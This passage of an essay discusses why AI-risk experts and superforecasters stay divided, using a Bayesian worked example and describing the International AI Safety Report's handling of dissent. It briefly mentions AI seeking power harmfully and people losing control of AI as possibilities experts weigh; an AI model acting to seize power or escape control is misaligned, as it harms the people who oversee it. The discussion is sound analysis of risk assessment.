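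The two groups also mostly wanted different evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, such as examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The worried group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. A study that resolved one group's main doubt would therefore often not have changed the other group's views.

Readers of the institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One suggested that the worried group needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point out that nothing like this had happened before. Another replied that this didn't make the long arguments any more reliable, and that their failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was a strong sign that they weren't good enough. This is a serious point, but superforecasters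 earned those records on questions that resolved fairly soon, so the records are weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100.

Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. A warning could therefore be delayed while everyone waited for someone else to change their mind first, as in the smoke-filled room experiment.

Such small shifts also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents in other disputes. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful progress even if nobody changes their mind.

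In May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters agreed that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their agreement about this less extreme danger doesn't show that they now agree about extinction, since the sceptics of 2023 already took severe long-run harm seriously.

### Why honest experts can stay apart

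Two experts can read the same result correctly, respond to it rationally and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that one thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a decisive threshold and the other thinks there is a 0.1% chance. A test then gives a result that is ten times likelier if the model has crossed it than if it hasn't. Bayes' rule tells each of them how far to move:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the result is if the model has crossed

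The first expert's odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. They become 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. The second expert's odds were 1 to 999 and become 10 to 999, or about 1%. More results of the same strength would have these effects:

| Results, each ten times likelier if the model has crossed | First expert | Second expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
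| 2 | 96% | 9% | 87 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 91% | 9 |

The evidence raises both experts' estimates, but it widens the gap between them before narrowing it. After two results, one expert is almost certain that the threshold has been crossed, while the other still thinks it unlikely. The second expert has raised his estimate ninetyfold, but an observer might still conclude that he is being stubborn.

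To reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the first expert needs evidence that is 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 times likelier if the model has crossed the threshold than if it hasn't. The second needs evidence about 9,000 times likelier, which a single benchmark could hardly provide. If a model below the threshold had even a 5% chance of getting the same score, through leaked answers or a faulty test, the score could be at most 20 times likelier from a model above it. To persuade the second expert with one result, testers would have to reduce the chance of a false alarm to about one in 9,000. A proof in Lean can meet that standard for a theorem, but the audits of SWE-bench suggest that ordinary tests fall far short of it.

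Several weaker tests could together provide equally strong evidence, but only if they don't share a flaw. High scores on four programming tests aren't four separate pieces of evidence if the model was trained on the answers to all of them.

The experts may also disagree about the test. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The first trusts the test and moves to 71%. The second notices that the model solved the hardest problems and failed easy ones, which he associates with memorised answers. He thinks this pattern is half as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that hasn't, so he moves down to 11%. They are now 60 points apart after seeing the same result. Checking whether the model was trained on the test problems would do more to bring them together than another high score on the same test.

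The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must have identical current estimates if they started with identical probabilities before seeing any evidence, and if each one's current estimate and rationality are common knowledge between them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is problematic, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. The forecasters of 2023 plainly had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

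### Stating the disagreement instead of ending it

Ministers may need advice before these estimates converge. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the UK's AI summit in November 2023, describes where experts agree and where they differ. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the content. They make no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part.

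For example, its first full edition, published on 29 January 2025, reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance of happening but deserved attention because it would be so severe. A minister who read this would know that reassurance from one adviser didn't reflect the whole field. But the passage doesn't give the number of experts who held each view or a probability for "modest". The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are better at both, though they include less about the underlying research.

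Speed is a bigger problem. The writers finished the first edition on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3's results 15 days later. Bengio added a note about them before publication, but the full panel had not assessed them. The organisers later acknowledged that AI was moving too fast for a yearly report and published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. The October update reported that developers had strengthened safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had taken that step with Claude Opus 4 almost five months earlier.

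The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, nine weeks before Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public. No yearly report could have helped with that decision, but one could prepare officials by giving them a shared vocabulary and a list of the disputes they are likely to face. To judge a single model, they would need something more like Bengio's note on o3, but written within days and with any dissent attached. His note appeared 40 days after OpenAI's announcement and gave only the chair's view.
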